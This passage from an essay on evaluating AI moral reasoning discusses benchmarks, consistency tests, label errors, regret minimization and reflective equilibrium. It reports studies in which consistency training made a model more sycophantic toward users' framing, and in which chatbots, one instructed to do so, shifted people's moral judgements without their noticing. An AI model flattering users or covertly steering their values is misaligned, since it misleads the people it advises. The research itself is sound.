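Chiu and colleagues concluded that leading models' moral reasoning was lacking and that neither a model's size nor its maths and coding results predicted how well it would do. Strong models typically scored between 60% and 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the comparison was unfair. The philosophers had to write rubrics listing everything a good analysis might mention, but the models had to write an analysis, and a sensible analysis leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore had each model write its own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and the benchmark's usual judge checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them.

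| Model | Score for its analysis | Experts' points covered by its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The three leading models covered 84–89% of the experts' points, so their lower scores on the original test don't show that they couldn't identify the rest. But the small models did almost as well. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81%, and it appears to be the model most impaired by Shaw and colleagues' unpleasant stories. A model can evidently list the considerations that bear on a case and still be easily distracted from them. The task may also be too easy, since a broad item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" might count as covering several of an expert's more specific points.

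On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in an expert's, across 11 models. They chose dilemmas on which the experts seemed to have the most to add, so the selection does not explain the models' lead. But about 59% of the models' extra points concern how to reason well, for example by connecting the argument to the conclusion or admitting uncertainty. The two sides were about even on the consequences of an act, with 878 points unique to models and 917 to experts. Experts more often added general duties and effects specific to the case, such as damage to someone's career. Zhu and Lazar concede that one could dispute whether all the models' extra points are moral considerations.

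Their last argument is about how the experts wrote their criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe something most good answers would include, without tying it to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the experts' criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. They changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. Some of the original criteria combined several demands, such as proposing something "suitable and humane", so an answer could make the main point and still get no credit. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 71% to 89%.

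Some of the rise to 89% was inevitable because more general criteria are easier to meet, so it doesn't show that the models should have scored 89% originally. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that decided which criteria were too strict, were also among those whose scores went up, which raises a concern about bias. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. A test that barely separates these two is of little use for measuring moral reasoning, even if every criterion now follows the rules.

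Zhu and Lazar argue more convincingly that, without knowing how people would do on the same task, we can't tell whether an original score of 60% is worse than human, as good or better. *MoReBench* contains a partial answer. Expert philosophers wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, aiming for high quality, and one group's essays averaged 0.53 and another's 0.55. But the paper describes a scale from 0 to 100, while its printed formula runs from −1 to 1, so these averages could mean about 54 out of 100 or about 77. The philosophers did worse than most of the models if the first figure is right, and slightly better than the best ones if the second is. Either way, their essays missed more than a fifth of what other experts' rubrics required.

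Using one expert's list as the standard can understate how well a model does. Suppose two philosophers each write down 20 equally important points about the same case, and 14 of the points are the same. Each philosopher would score 70% against the other's list. A model that scored 70% against either list would be doing as well as a philosopher, but would seem to have missed 30% of what matters. The benchmark's second expert edited the first one's list instead of writing a separate one, so we can't tell from the data how much two experts would differ. It would be worth having several experts write lists independently for the same cases, and requiring only the points that nearly all of them include.

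Experts' judgements are still useful here. The two groups of essays had opposite conclusions but scored about the same, which suggests that the rubrics don't favour one side. But experts seem to agree on a fairly basic set of considerations, most of which models now cover. Deciding how much each consideration should count is harder, and giving credit for mentioning both A's extra years and B's children does little to test that.

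Other low scores may have similar causes. RIET Lab tested twelve leading models on a small benchmark on applying moral principles. Follow-up experiments suggested that much of the models' poor performance came from the required output format and the task's framing.

### Consistency as evidence

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing the correct answers. If a model picks whichever of A and B comes first, it cannot be responding only to facts about the patients. Many models do badly on this kind of test. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the moral of a fable from several options. The best models contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases when the framing of the choice changed.

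The reverse inference, from consistency to good judgement, is much weaker. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue better about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that in each the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. For every dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it preferred. They then tested the model on other cases.

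| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became about twice as consistent, but its judgement got no better and on some measures got slightly worse. It also wrote far more sentences about what one "must" or "should" do. The researchers suggest that rewarding firm verdicts teaches a model to reach one quickly, and that the easiest premise to start from is whatever the user has just said. If two friends quarrel and each consults such a model, it will reliably tell each of them that they are right.

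Showing the original model four worked examples in its prompt produced the same pattern without any training. The first figure fell to 2.1%, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29%. These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models. They still show that consistency can improve without better judgement.

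A stricter kind of consistency involves several choices at once. If cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than disrespect, then cruelty should be worse than disrespect. Choices that fit together like this are called transitive, and if they aren't transitive, the options can't be ranked from worst to least bad. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models on violations of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety. Each model picked the worse violation in each of the 21 possible pairs. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

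In 60% of the sets, a single ranking fitted all 21 of the model's choices, counting even a slight lean as a choice. All 21 choices fitted a ranking with at least 90% probability each in only 13% of the sets. Even so, the 60% is far above chance. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to settle 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them correspond to a ranking of seven items, so a model that chose at random would produce a ranking about once in 400 attempts.

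But a ranking can also arise from something morally irrelevant, such as the order of the options. If each pair follows the order of a fixed list, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking that matches the list. Swapping the options exposes this, and in 87% of comparisons the swap changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the swap and as the second least bad after it.

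Researchers often average over such variations, which hides the problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five, with a ranking in ten of its twelve separate sets, yet none of those rankings matched its averaged one. All five models had to answer without reasoning first, so models that reason before they answer may do better.

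### How people reason about kidneys

Failing a transitivity test does not prove that someone ignores reasons either. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty people about who should receive a kidney and why. The interviewees weighed the same features differently, and many used rules of thumb to simplify hard choices. Some changed their minds, or felt unsure because they thought they lacked information.

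A choice model can deal with differences in importance by fitting separate weights for each person. Rules of thumb are more difficult. Take someone who reasons as follows: if one patient would gain over 10 years more than the other, choose that patient; otherwise, choose the one with more children. This is a reasonable way to keep small differences in life expectancy from deciding the matter. Now suppose there are three patients:

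| Patient | Years gained | Young children |
|---|---|---|
| E | 30 | 0 |
| F | 20 | 1 |
| G | 10 | 2 |

The person picks F over E because the gap is only 10 years and F has a child. They pick G over F for the same reason. But the gap between E and G is 20 years, so they pick E over G. Their choices form a cycle, although they followed the same rule each time and can explain every choice. A model that adds up weighted features gives each patient a total score, and ranking patients by score can't produce a cycle, so the model will get at least one of these three choices wrong whatever its weights. A decision tree that checks the difference in years first would get all three right.

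The weighted model could still score well overall, because circles like this come up only with certain combinations of patients. To find out whether it has captured how someone reasons, a researcher can ask the person to describe their rule, then look for pairs on which the rule and the fitted model disagree. The person's choices on those pairs show which better describes their reasoning. People are not always right about their own reasoning, so the model will sometimes be more accurate than the rule they described.

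## Deciding whether the model or the judgement is mistaken

Suppose a participant gives a kidney to patient A, who would gain more years of life, while the model picks patient B, who has two young children. An ordinary test counts this disagreement as the model's error, but the participant may have misread the case or answered on a whim, and a model fitted to thousands of other answers could give the better verdict. Before correcting either, it helps to know how likely each is to be wrong.

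### What a disagreement shows by itself

Say the participant's judgements are right 90% of the time and the model's verdicts 80% of the time. Each case has two possible verdicts, exactly one of which is right, and the participant and the model make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases one would expect:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement right | 72 | 18 |
| Judgement wrong | 8 | 2 |

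They disagree in 26 cases, and the judgement is wrong in eight of those. So when the two disagree, the judgement is wrong with probability 8/26, or 0.31. If h is the accuracy of the judgements and m that of the model, the general formula is

P(judgement wrong, given a disagreement) = (1 − h) · m / [(1 − h) · m + h · (1 − m)]

When a model that is right 80% of the time disagrees with a tired participant who is right only 70% of the time, the probability that the participant's judgement is the mistaken one is 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63. If their errors are independent, the judgement is more likely to be mistaken than the model whenever the model is more accurate than the person.

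But a model that learned from people's judgements will have learned some of their mistakes. Suppose it is still right in 80% of the cases that people get right, but in only 30% of the cases that they get wrong. It then corrects three of their ten mistakes and repeats the other seven. When the model and a judgement disagree, the probability that the judgement is wrong is now 3/21, or 0.14, less than half the original figure.

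The model's 80% is also suspect, because researchers measure agreement with people's judgements rather than with the truth. The same 80% agreement could reflect different levels of accuracy. If the model's errors are independent of people's, the model is right 87.5% of the time, and when the two disagree, the person's judgement is wrong with probability 0.44. If the model repeats seven in ten of people's mistakes, it is right 76% of the time, and that probability falls to 0.15.

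Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new scan against an older test that makes mistakes. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that compared chest scans for COVID-19 with a swab test that can miss early infections. The scans appeared to clear only 25% of the uninfected patients, but some of the patients counted as uninfected may have had the disease.

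*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews statistical methods for correcting such results. Some work only if the older test's error rates are known. Others estimate the error rates from the pattern of results across several tests, but require an assumption about how the tests' errors are related. Different assumptions give different estimates and can still fit the data well, so collecting more labels from the same people may not reveal how many of their mistakes a model shares.

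Shared errors can also distort comparisons between models. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which two new tests were compared using an imperfect reference test. The estimated difference in their accuracy was strongly biased only if one new test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A model trained on the labellers' own answers would have this kind of advantage over one trained on answers from another country, because it would share more of the labellers' errors.

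### What it means for a judgement to be right

What the 90% means also depends on what makes a moral judgement right. Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. For them, 90% is the share of judgements that match those facts, and nobody can check it directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some realists think reflective equilibrium provides evidence about the facts, so they could still use it to estimate the figure.

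Constructivists hold that what is right depends in some way on what people would accept under suitable conditions. On this view, a researcher could estimate the figure by having people reconsider a sample of judgements under those conditions and counting how many they still accept. Relativists think that a judgement is right only relative to the standards of a person or a culture. If the participant and the people behind the training data have different standards, A can be right by one set and B by the other, and the formula does not apply. The formula also doesn't apply if both choices are equally justified, which T. M. Scanlon considers possible without accepting relativism.

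In a more modest sense that researchers can measure, a participant's answer is "right" if it is the one they usually give. This is enough to find out whether an answer was a slip, but it doesn't settle who should get the kidney.

### Five checks, in order

Delphi-Hybrid settled conflicts between verdicts by adding up weights. A researcher who can still talk to the participant has the better option of looking for the cause:

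| Question | How to find out | What the finding allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the person and the model read the case alike? | Ask the person to retell it; give the model a paraphrase | If not, reword the case and start again. Neither is wrong yet |
| 2. Does the person repeat the answer? | Present the case again some days later | If not, treat the label as doubtful and don't count it against the model |
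| 3. Is a relevant fact missing from the model's input? | Ask the person for reasons | If so, add the fact and test the model on new cases |
| 4. Does the judgement show a known bias? | Change the order or the wording | If so, set the judgement aside, without assuming that the model is right |
| 5. Are reasonable people divided? | Ask more people under the same good conditions | If so, replace the single label with the split |

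The order saves work, because it is pointless to look for bias in an answer to a different question, or to ask 50 more people about a sentence with two meanings.

Misreadings can be hard to spot when a model gives an ordinary word an unusual meaning. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), GPT-4 and paid online workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 vaccines in New York. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed tags, was only 0.20 for "Health Education & Support". The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have interpreted the tag differently from the workers. The same could happen with "wrong" if a participant takes it to mean "blameworthy" and the model uses it to mean "harmful". A difference in meaning is a more likely explanation than noise if people agree closely with each other and the model differs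 from them in a consistent direction.

Asking a participant the same question again is a good way to tell whether they or the model made the mistake. If a participant gives their usual answer 86% of the time and a model predicts that usual answer 90% of the time, the formula above gives a probability of 0.59 that the participant's answer was a slip when the two disagree. This probability rises to 0.90 if the participant gives the other answer when asked again, and falls to 0.19 if they repeat their first answer. However, a participant who changes their answer for a stated reason has not slipped, and the new answer is the better label.

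Sometimes a dataset is old and nobody can ask the participants again. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) describes a way to find suspicious labels in subjective tasks, such as sorting texts by the moral concerns they express. A language model labels a text whose human label is already in its prompt, so it could just copy that label. If it gives a different one, the method treats the human label as doubtful. The researchers then compared the model's decisions with people's judgements. The method is a sensible way to choose which labels to review, but a model shouldn't replace the labels that will be used to test it.

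To look for missing facts, the researcher asks the participant why they chose A. The full description may have mentioned that B often skipped dialysis, while the model received only the years gained and the number of children. If the participant switches to B once the researcher removes that detail, the detail explains the disagreement. Participants also fill gaps with their own assumptions, such as that B's children have another parent to look after them. The researcher can test whether an assumption mattered by stating the fact explicitly, in both versions if necessary.

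A judgement that changes with the order or wording of the cases is poor evidence against the model, but that doesn't make the model right. The model may have learned the same bias from other people's answers, or have one of its own, so it should be tested with the same changes.

If people who meet all the conditions still split 55 to 45, there is no single verdict for the model to match. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from four labelling tasks in education. Pushing a model's agreement with people's labels beyond what the ambiguity of a task allows risks fitting the model to the noise and biases in those labels.

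When none of the checks turns up a problem, the disagreement counts as the model's error. The participant could still be wrong, as whole societies have been, but showing this requires a moral argument, and people differ over how strong that argument must be.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that checking only the disagreements, which medical researchers call discrepancy analysis, is generally not recommended because its results are biased. In the 100 cases above, the model matches 74 of the judgements. A flawless review of the 26 disagreements corrects eight labels and raises the score to 82%, although the model is right in only 80 cases. The other two are cases in which the model and the label are both wrong, and they still count as correct because nobody reviewed them. For the model that repeats people's mistakes, the score would rise from 79% to 82%, while its true accuracy is 75%.

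The checks can raise a model's score even if they are no better than chance, because they can change only the labels that the model failed to match. Deciding each disagreement by a coin toss would raise the first model's score from 74% to about 87%.

The proposed remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements too. If a random half of the 74 agreements contains one wrong label, there are probably about two in all, and the estimate falls back to 80%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues think more research is needed on whether this removes enough of the bias.

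### Scientific regret minimization

With millions of answers, nobody can question each participant, but the other answers can help to show which ones are odd. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed a method for this and tried it on 15,226,477 decisions from the Moral Machine, the online experiment about driverless cars. In all of these decisions, an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The method has six steps:

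1. Train a flexible model. The researchers used a neural network that received the number of each of 20 kinds of character on either side (such as girls, female doctors or dogs), the side the car was heading for, and the state of the crossing signal. They trained it on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same data. Theirs gave each kind of character a value and added up the values on each side. It subtracted a penalty if the pedestrians were crossing illegally, and another if the car had to swerve to save them.
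3. List the dilemmas on which the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Look for what these dilemmas have in common, and add it to the readable model as a principle.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the readable model predicts about as well as the network.
6. Test the new principles in separate experiments.

The usual approach would skip the network and compare the readable model directly with people's answers. The trouble is that the answers contain noise. Let f be what people would answer on average in each case, g the readable model's prediction, and σ² the variance of the noise. The average squared gap between answers and predictions is then

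E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Only the first term measures the readable model's error. A researcher who works through the largest gaps will often be studying noise, especially with many cases, because the largest chance deviation grows with the number of cases. Comparing g with the network's prediction f̂ replaces σ² with terms that depend on the network's error, f̂ − f. These terms shrink as the network sees more data, so with enough data its predictions become a better guide to the readable model's errors than people's answers are. "Regret" in the name refers to errors on cases that the readable model could have predicted.

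The Moral Machine data differed most from the models' predictions on a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99.4% of 649 participants let the car kill the people. The readable model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in each, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants had chosen to kill the people. Sampling error among 649 participants is only a few percentage points, so the record of that dilemma is probably wrong. Someone working from the raw data might have invented a principle to explain why participants spared the animals.

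The differences between the two models were more useful. In one typical dilemma, the readable model predicted that 70% of participants would let the car hit a person crossing illegally rather than swerve into an animal crossing legally. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. The readable model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added the principle that people come before animals whatever the signal shows. Another group of large differences led them to a principle that favours the young over the old.

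After four rounds, the readable model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. This is a small gain, but the additions say something about how people decide. The researchers tested three of them on 2,086 new recruits:

- Criminals partly lose the priority that people have over animals. Participants saved them from being hit instead of a dog 11–28% less often than they saved other people.
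- Children who cross illegally get some leniency if they are alone, but less if an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant.
- When there is no crossing signal, women and athletes in the car's path get more benefit of the doubt than men and large people do. All four predicted differences were significant.

These results show that the method can find real patterns in people's judgements but cannot distinguish a moral principle from a prejudice. Agrawal and colleagues connect the result about criminals with research on dehumanisation, and suggest that participants may have reasoned backwards from whom they wanted to save. Both patterns are predictable, so the network learns them and the readable model then has to reproduce them. The method removes errors that vary from one answer to the next but keeps those that most people share.

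The method also needs a great deal of data. With small samples, the network predicted worse than the readable model, so a researcher with a few thousand kidney choices might copy the network's mistakes. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) use the psychology model Centaur instead of training a new network, and have another language model propose the revisions. This worked well on a decision task without moral content. It would be riskier for moral cases, since small changes of wording can distort Centaur's moral ratings.

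### Daniels's independence constraint

Correcting a judgement requires evidence that doesn't rest on that judgement. Norman Daniels made a version of this requirement part of wide reflective equilibrium. Under his independence constraint, the judgements that support someone's moral principles must not be the same ones that support their background theories, such as a theory of personal responsibility.

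In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone judges that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle that matches. They defend the principle with the theories that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these theories support the principle. But if the person believes the theory about responsibility only because of the original judgement, the argument is circular and adds nothing.

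A learned model's prediction can be independent of a single answer but still depend on the person's general outlook. Suppose a researcher trains a model on 60 of a participant's choices, and its prediction for the 61st differs from what the participant chose. The model wasn't trained on that choice, so the difference is evidence that the choice is out of line with the others. But if the participant undervalued childless patients in all 61 choices, the model will undervalue them too, and its predictions won't reveal the mistake.

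One of the two main objections to the constraint came from D. W. Haslett, who argued in 1987 that it encourages people to hold back some of the judgements that support their principles and use them to support the background theories instead. Carl Knight replied that the constraint doesn't allow this, because a judgement that supports the principles counts as doing so whether or not anyone holds it back. Holding cases back is normal when testing a model, but it creates only a little independence if the held-out answers come from the same people as the training answers.

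Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because anyone who made up background theories to fit their judgements would not be following the method. But circularity can be unintentional, since the developers of a language model may not know that its training data included the opinions they later test it on. Daniels was also concerned with a different problem, that a principle may fit someone's judgements by accident. DePaul answers that considering enough cases would expose such accidents, and Margaret Holmgren suggests both considering enough cases and keeping the constraint.

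For models, DePaul's remedy works against accidental patterns. More cases would soon reveal a model that always picks the younger patient, but not a prejudice that runs through all the answers, so Daniels's constraint is still necessary. Evidence that satisfies that constraint could come from people with a different history, or from facts that nobody inferred from the judgements, such as how children fare after a parent's transplant.

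A second language model is a doubtful source of independent evidence. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama 3.1's tags matched GPT-4's more closely (a score of 0.62) than either model's tags matched the majority tags of unassisted workers (0.44 for Llama 3.1 and 0.47 for GPT-4). If two models contradict a participant, they may be making the same mistake.

### How a model's advice changes people's judgements

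Independence can also fail in the other direction, when people's judgements come to depend on the model. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave people advice written by ChatGPT on either the switch or the push version of the trolley problem. Some of the advice argued for sacrificing one person to save five, and some argued against it. The researchers told participants that the advice came from either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". They recruited 1,851 people and analysed responses from the 767 who could later identify both the advisor and the advice.

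The advice influenced people's judgements in both versions, and by about as much when they knew that it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. The judgements participants said they would have made without the advice still depended on which advice they got, which means they could not discount its influence. So it isn't enough to ask participants to ignore what a model told them.

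One might hope that people were responding to ChatGPT's arguments, in which case changing their minds could be a kind of reflection. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this on the push version by removing the argument from some of the advice and leaving only the recommendation. Among the 1,269 people they analysed, the following shares thought the push was right:

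| Stated source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a hard dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it. The size of the effect is less certain. Everyone received advice, so the figures don't show what people would have said without any. Both experiments also excluded people who could not recall the advice, and those people were probably less influenced by it.

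Waiting for the influence to wear off may not help. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them, with instructions to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise ratings below it. Among the 47 who came back about two weeks later, the average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the discussion and was 6.8 when they returned. For the 26 who also had low ratings, the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

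The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Averaging high and low ratings together, as in the neutral condition, could hide this drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but with so few participants the result needs repeating. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion because participants rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but this evidence is indirect.

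Schroeder and colleagues measured how such influence changes a model's score on a tagging task, which, like moral judgement, is open to interpretation. When workers saw GPT-4's suggested tags before choosing their own, GPT-4's score against their majority tags rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident. When the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen, the share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers accepted rose from 8% to 38%.

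Advice from a model can make people's judgements more confident, more stable and more alike without making them any better considered. This is a problem for anyone who uses confidence, stability and agreement to identify considered judgements.

### Keeping the test separate from the revision

A judgement that somebody revised after seeing the model's verdict cannot also test the model. Radiologists have a similar rule. Pavlou and colleagues warn that a doctor who knows the result of a new scan may search the reference images harder for signs of disease, and that accuracy looks too high if the new scan is itself part of the evidence for the final diagnosis. The usual safeguard is for whoever reads the reference test not to know the result of the new one. For moral judgements, a protocol could work like this:

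1. The researchers fix the cases, the five checks and the rules for changing a label. They stop training the model, record its verdicts, and lock them away.
2. Participants judge the cases without seeing any model's output. They give reasons and a confidence rating, and say whether they have discussed the cases with a chatbot. They judge some of the cases again a week or two later.
3. One person compares the judgements with the model's verdicts, and selects all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. This person takes no further part in judging.
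4. Reviewers receive the selected cases in random order, without the model's verdicts and without knowing which cases are disagreements. They run the same checks on all of them.
5. The researchers report the model's score before and after the review, the number of labels that changed in each direction, and the cases they set aside as misread or divided.
6. Only then may participants see the model's verdicts and reconsider their own. The researchers store these revised judgements separately and don't use them to score this model or any later version of it.

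In step 4, the reviewers also have to run the order and wording checks on the model. An assistant can do this for them and withhold the results until they have finished with the labels.

The revised judgements from step 6 may still be better than the originals. Perhaps the model's verdict on A and B led participants to consider something they had overlooked, such as what would happen to B's children if B died. To find out whether this point has merit, the researchers can present it to new participants who have never seen the model's verdict. They should leave out any recommendation or mention of AI, and include the best reply on behalf of patient A, written by someone else. If the new participants favour B more often than a similar group that heard neither argument, the difference is at least not due to being told what a model chose.

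## How far a considered judgement may be revised

Suppose a participant firmly judges that patient B, who has two young children, should get the kidney. The judgement passes every check for misreading, inconsistency and bias. A model with an excellent test record picks patient A, who would gain more years of life. The participant has no error left to correct, so they can only keep the judgement or change their mind about who should get the kidney. Whether they should change their mind depends on how much revision reflective equilibrium allows, and philosophers disagree about that.

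### Four views of how much may change

The most cautious view is narrow reflective equilibrium, which matches principles to a person's initial judgements and changes the judgements only to smooth out irregularities. It makes sense when the aim is to find out what somebody already thinks. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out, Rawls once wrote that moral theory could set aside the question of truth and study the moral conceptions people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions. Fitting a choice model to one person's kidney choices is similar when the model ignores the occasional answer that doesn't fit the rest. Under narrow equilibrium, the firm judgement about B stays, and the model's description of the participant is wrong. The obvious drawback is that this method makes a prejudiced person's views more consistent but leaves the prejudice in place. Rawls and Daniels described narrow equilibrium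 without endorsing it.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin allows more change but gives initial commitments the benefit of the doubt. People can easily make their beliefs coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit, so she thinks a coherent set of beliefs also needs support from outside itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts that a consideration with no initial support can sometimes dislodge a commitment that has some, but the person needs a reason to give the commitment up. *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* (Baumberger and Brun, 2021) develops her account and describes an equilibrium as stable between a conservative pull from the initial commitments and a progressive pull from the aims of inquiry. On Elgin's account, then, a participant can keep a judgement that the model contradicts until there is a reason to give it up. The bare output "A" gives the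 participant no reason to think that B's children don't matter, although the model's record may be a reason to look at the case again.

Rawls's provisional fixed points are judgements such as that racial discrimination is unjust. People are surer of these than of any theory, so it is sensible to reject a theory that conflicts with them. They are less sure how a society should distribute wealth, and Rawls thought they should be readier to follow a principle on that question. But he also wrote that "even the judgments we take provisionally as fixed points are liable to revision". On Rawls's view, if a model ranked kidney patients by race, that would be a failure of the model, whatever its record. The judgement about B is a much weaker candidate for a fixed point, because well-informed people disagree about it. The participant's certainty isn't enough to make it one, since, as Brandt objected,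 confidence alone doesn't make a moral belief credible.

Michael DePaul's radual view gives initial judgements no priority. Someone may read Marx or Nietzsche, come to see morality quite differently, and drop most of what they used to believe. This view is attractive because some people start with bad moral judgements, and a method that favours initial judgements could keep them from changing their minds. It also departs less from Rawls than it sounds, since he wrote that a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift".

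Even the radical view gives the model no authority of its own. According to the Stanford entry, principles and theories affect an equilibrium only by convincing the person. If the participant hears the whole case for A and still judges that B should get the kidney, the radical view doesn't require a change. It permits a change of any size, but only if the case for A convinces the participant. Being convinced by the case is different from going along with a machine. In the experiments by Krügel and colleagues, people followed ChatGPT's advice about as often without an argument as with one.

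So on all four views the participant may keep the judgement about B for now, and on three of them a good argument could overturn it. The views differ most over how good the argument has to be.

A judgement can also be revised without being reversed. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe an imaginary person called Oona who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She first sets aside her belief that the American economy is unjust, because envy of the very rich might explain it. She then compares a utilitarian principle with one close to Rawls's and finds that the second fits her remaining judgements better, though not perfectly. To improve the fit, she weakens "hard work deserves a reward" to "hard work entitles one to a reward". She also now wants taxes to pay for education and healthcare, rather than to give everyone a good life.

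The participant could make a similar change by deciding that B's children give B a strong claim to help with childcare but no extra claim to a kidney. A test that records only "A" or "B" would show this as a complete reversal.

### A formal model

Words like "presumption" and "priority" leave open how much a judgement counts. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced them with numbers and wrote rules that a computer can follow. A simulated person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which consists of a few sentences used as principles. The researchers specify in advance which sentences follow from which. Three measures then score the person's position, with 1 as the best score on each:

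- Account is how well the theory fits the current commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and of 0.3 for everything it implies that the person hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity is higher for theories that have few principles and many consequences.
- Faithfulness is how much of the starting point survives. There is a penalty of 1 for every initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, while new commitments cost nothing.

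If N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one, the formulas are

account = 1 − (penalties / N)²

systematicity = 1 − [(number of principles − 1) / number of consequences]²

faithfulness = 1 − (penalties / N)²

where a principle counts among its own consequences. The total score is a weighted sum,

Z = α_A · account + α_S · systematicity + α_F · faithfulness

with weights that add up to 1.

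The simulated person starts with the initial commitments and picks the theory that gives the highest total score. They then keep that theory and pick the commitments that give the highest total score, and they continue alternating between the two until nothing changes. No step can lower the score, and there are only finitely many positions, so the process always ends.

Here is a small example. A participant has judged four pairs of kidney patients. In the first two pairs nobody has children, and the participant picked whoever would gain more years. In the third, one patient has young children and would also gain more years, and the participant picked that patient. The fourth pair is A and B, and the participant picked B. Three principles are available:

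- Years: the patient who would gain more years always gets the kidney.
- Childless pairs: if neither patient has young children, the one who would gain more years gets it.
- Parents: a patient with young children comes before a patient without.

That makes seven sentences. The participant can adopt Years alone and switch to A, or adopt the other two principles together and keep B. Either way the theory settles all seven sentences and the commitments can match it exactly, so account is 1. Switching to A reverses one initial commitment, which lowers faithfulness to 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980. Keeping B requires a second principle, which lowers systematicity by the same amount.

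| | Years alone, switch to A | Two principles, keep B |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.980 |
| Faithfulness | 0.980 | 1 |
| Total with weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Total with weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.986 | 0.998 |

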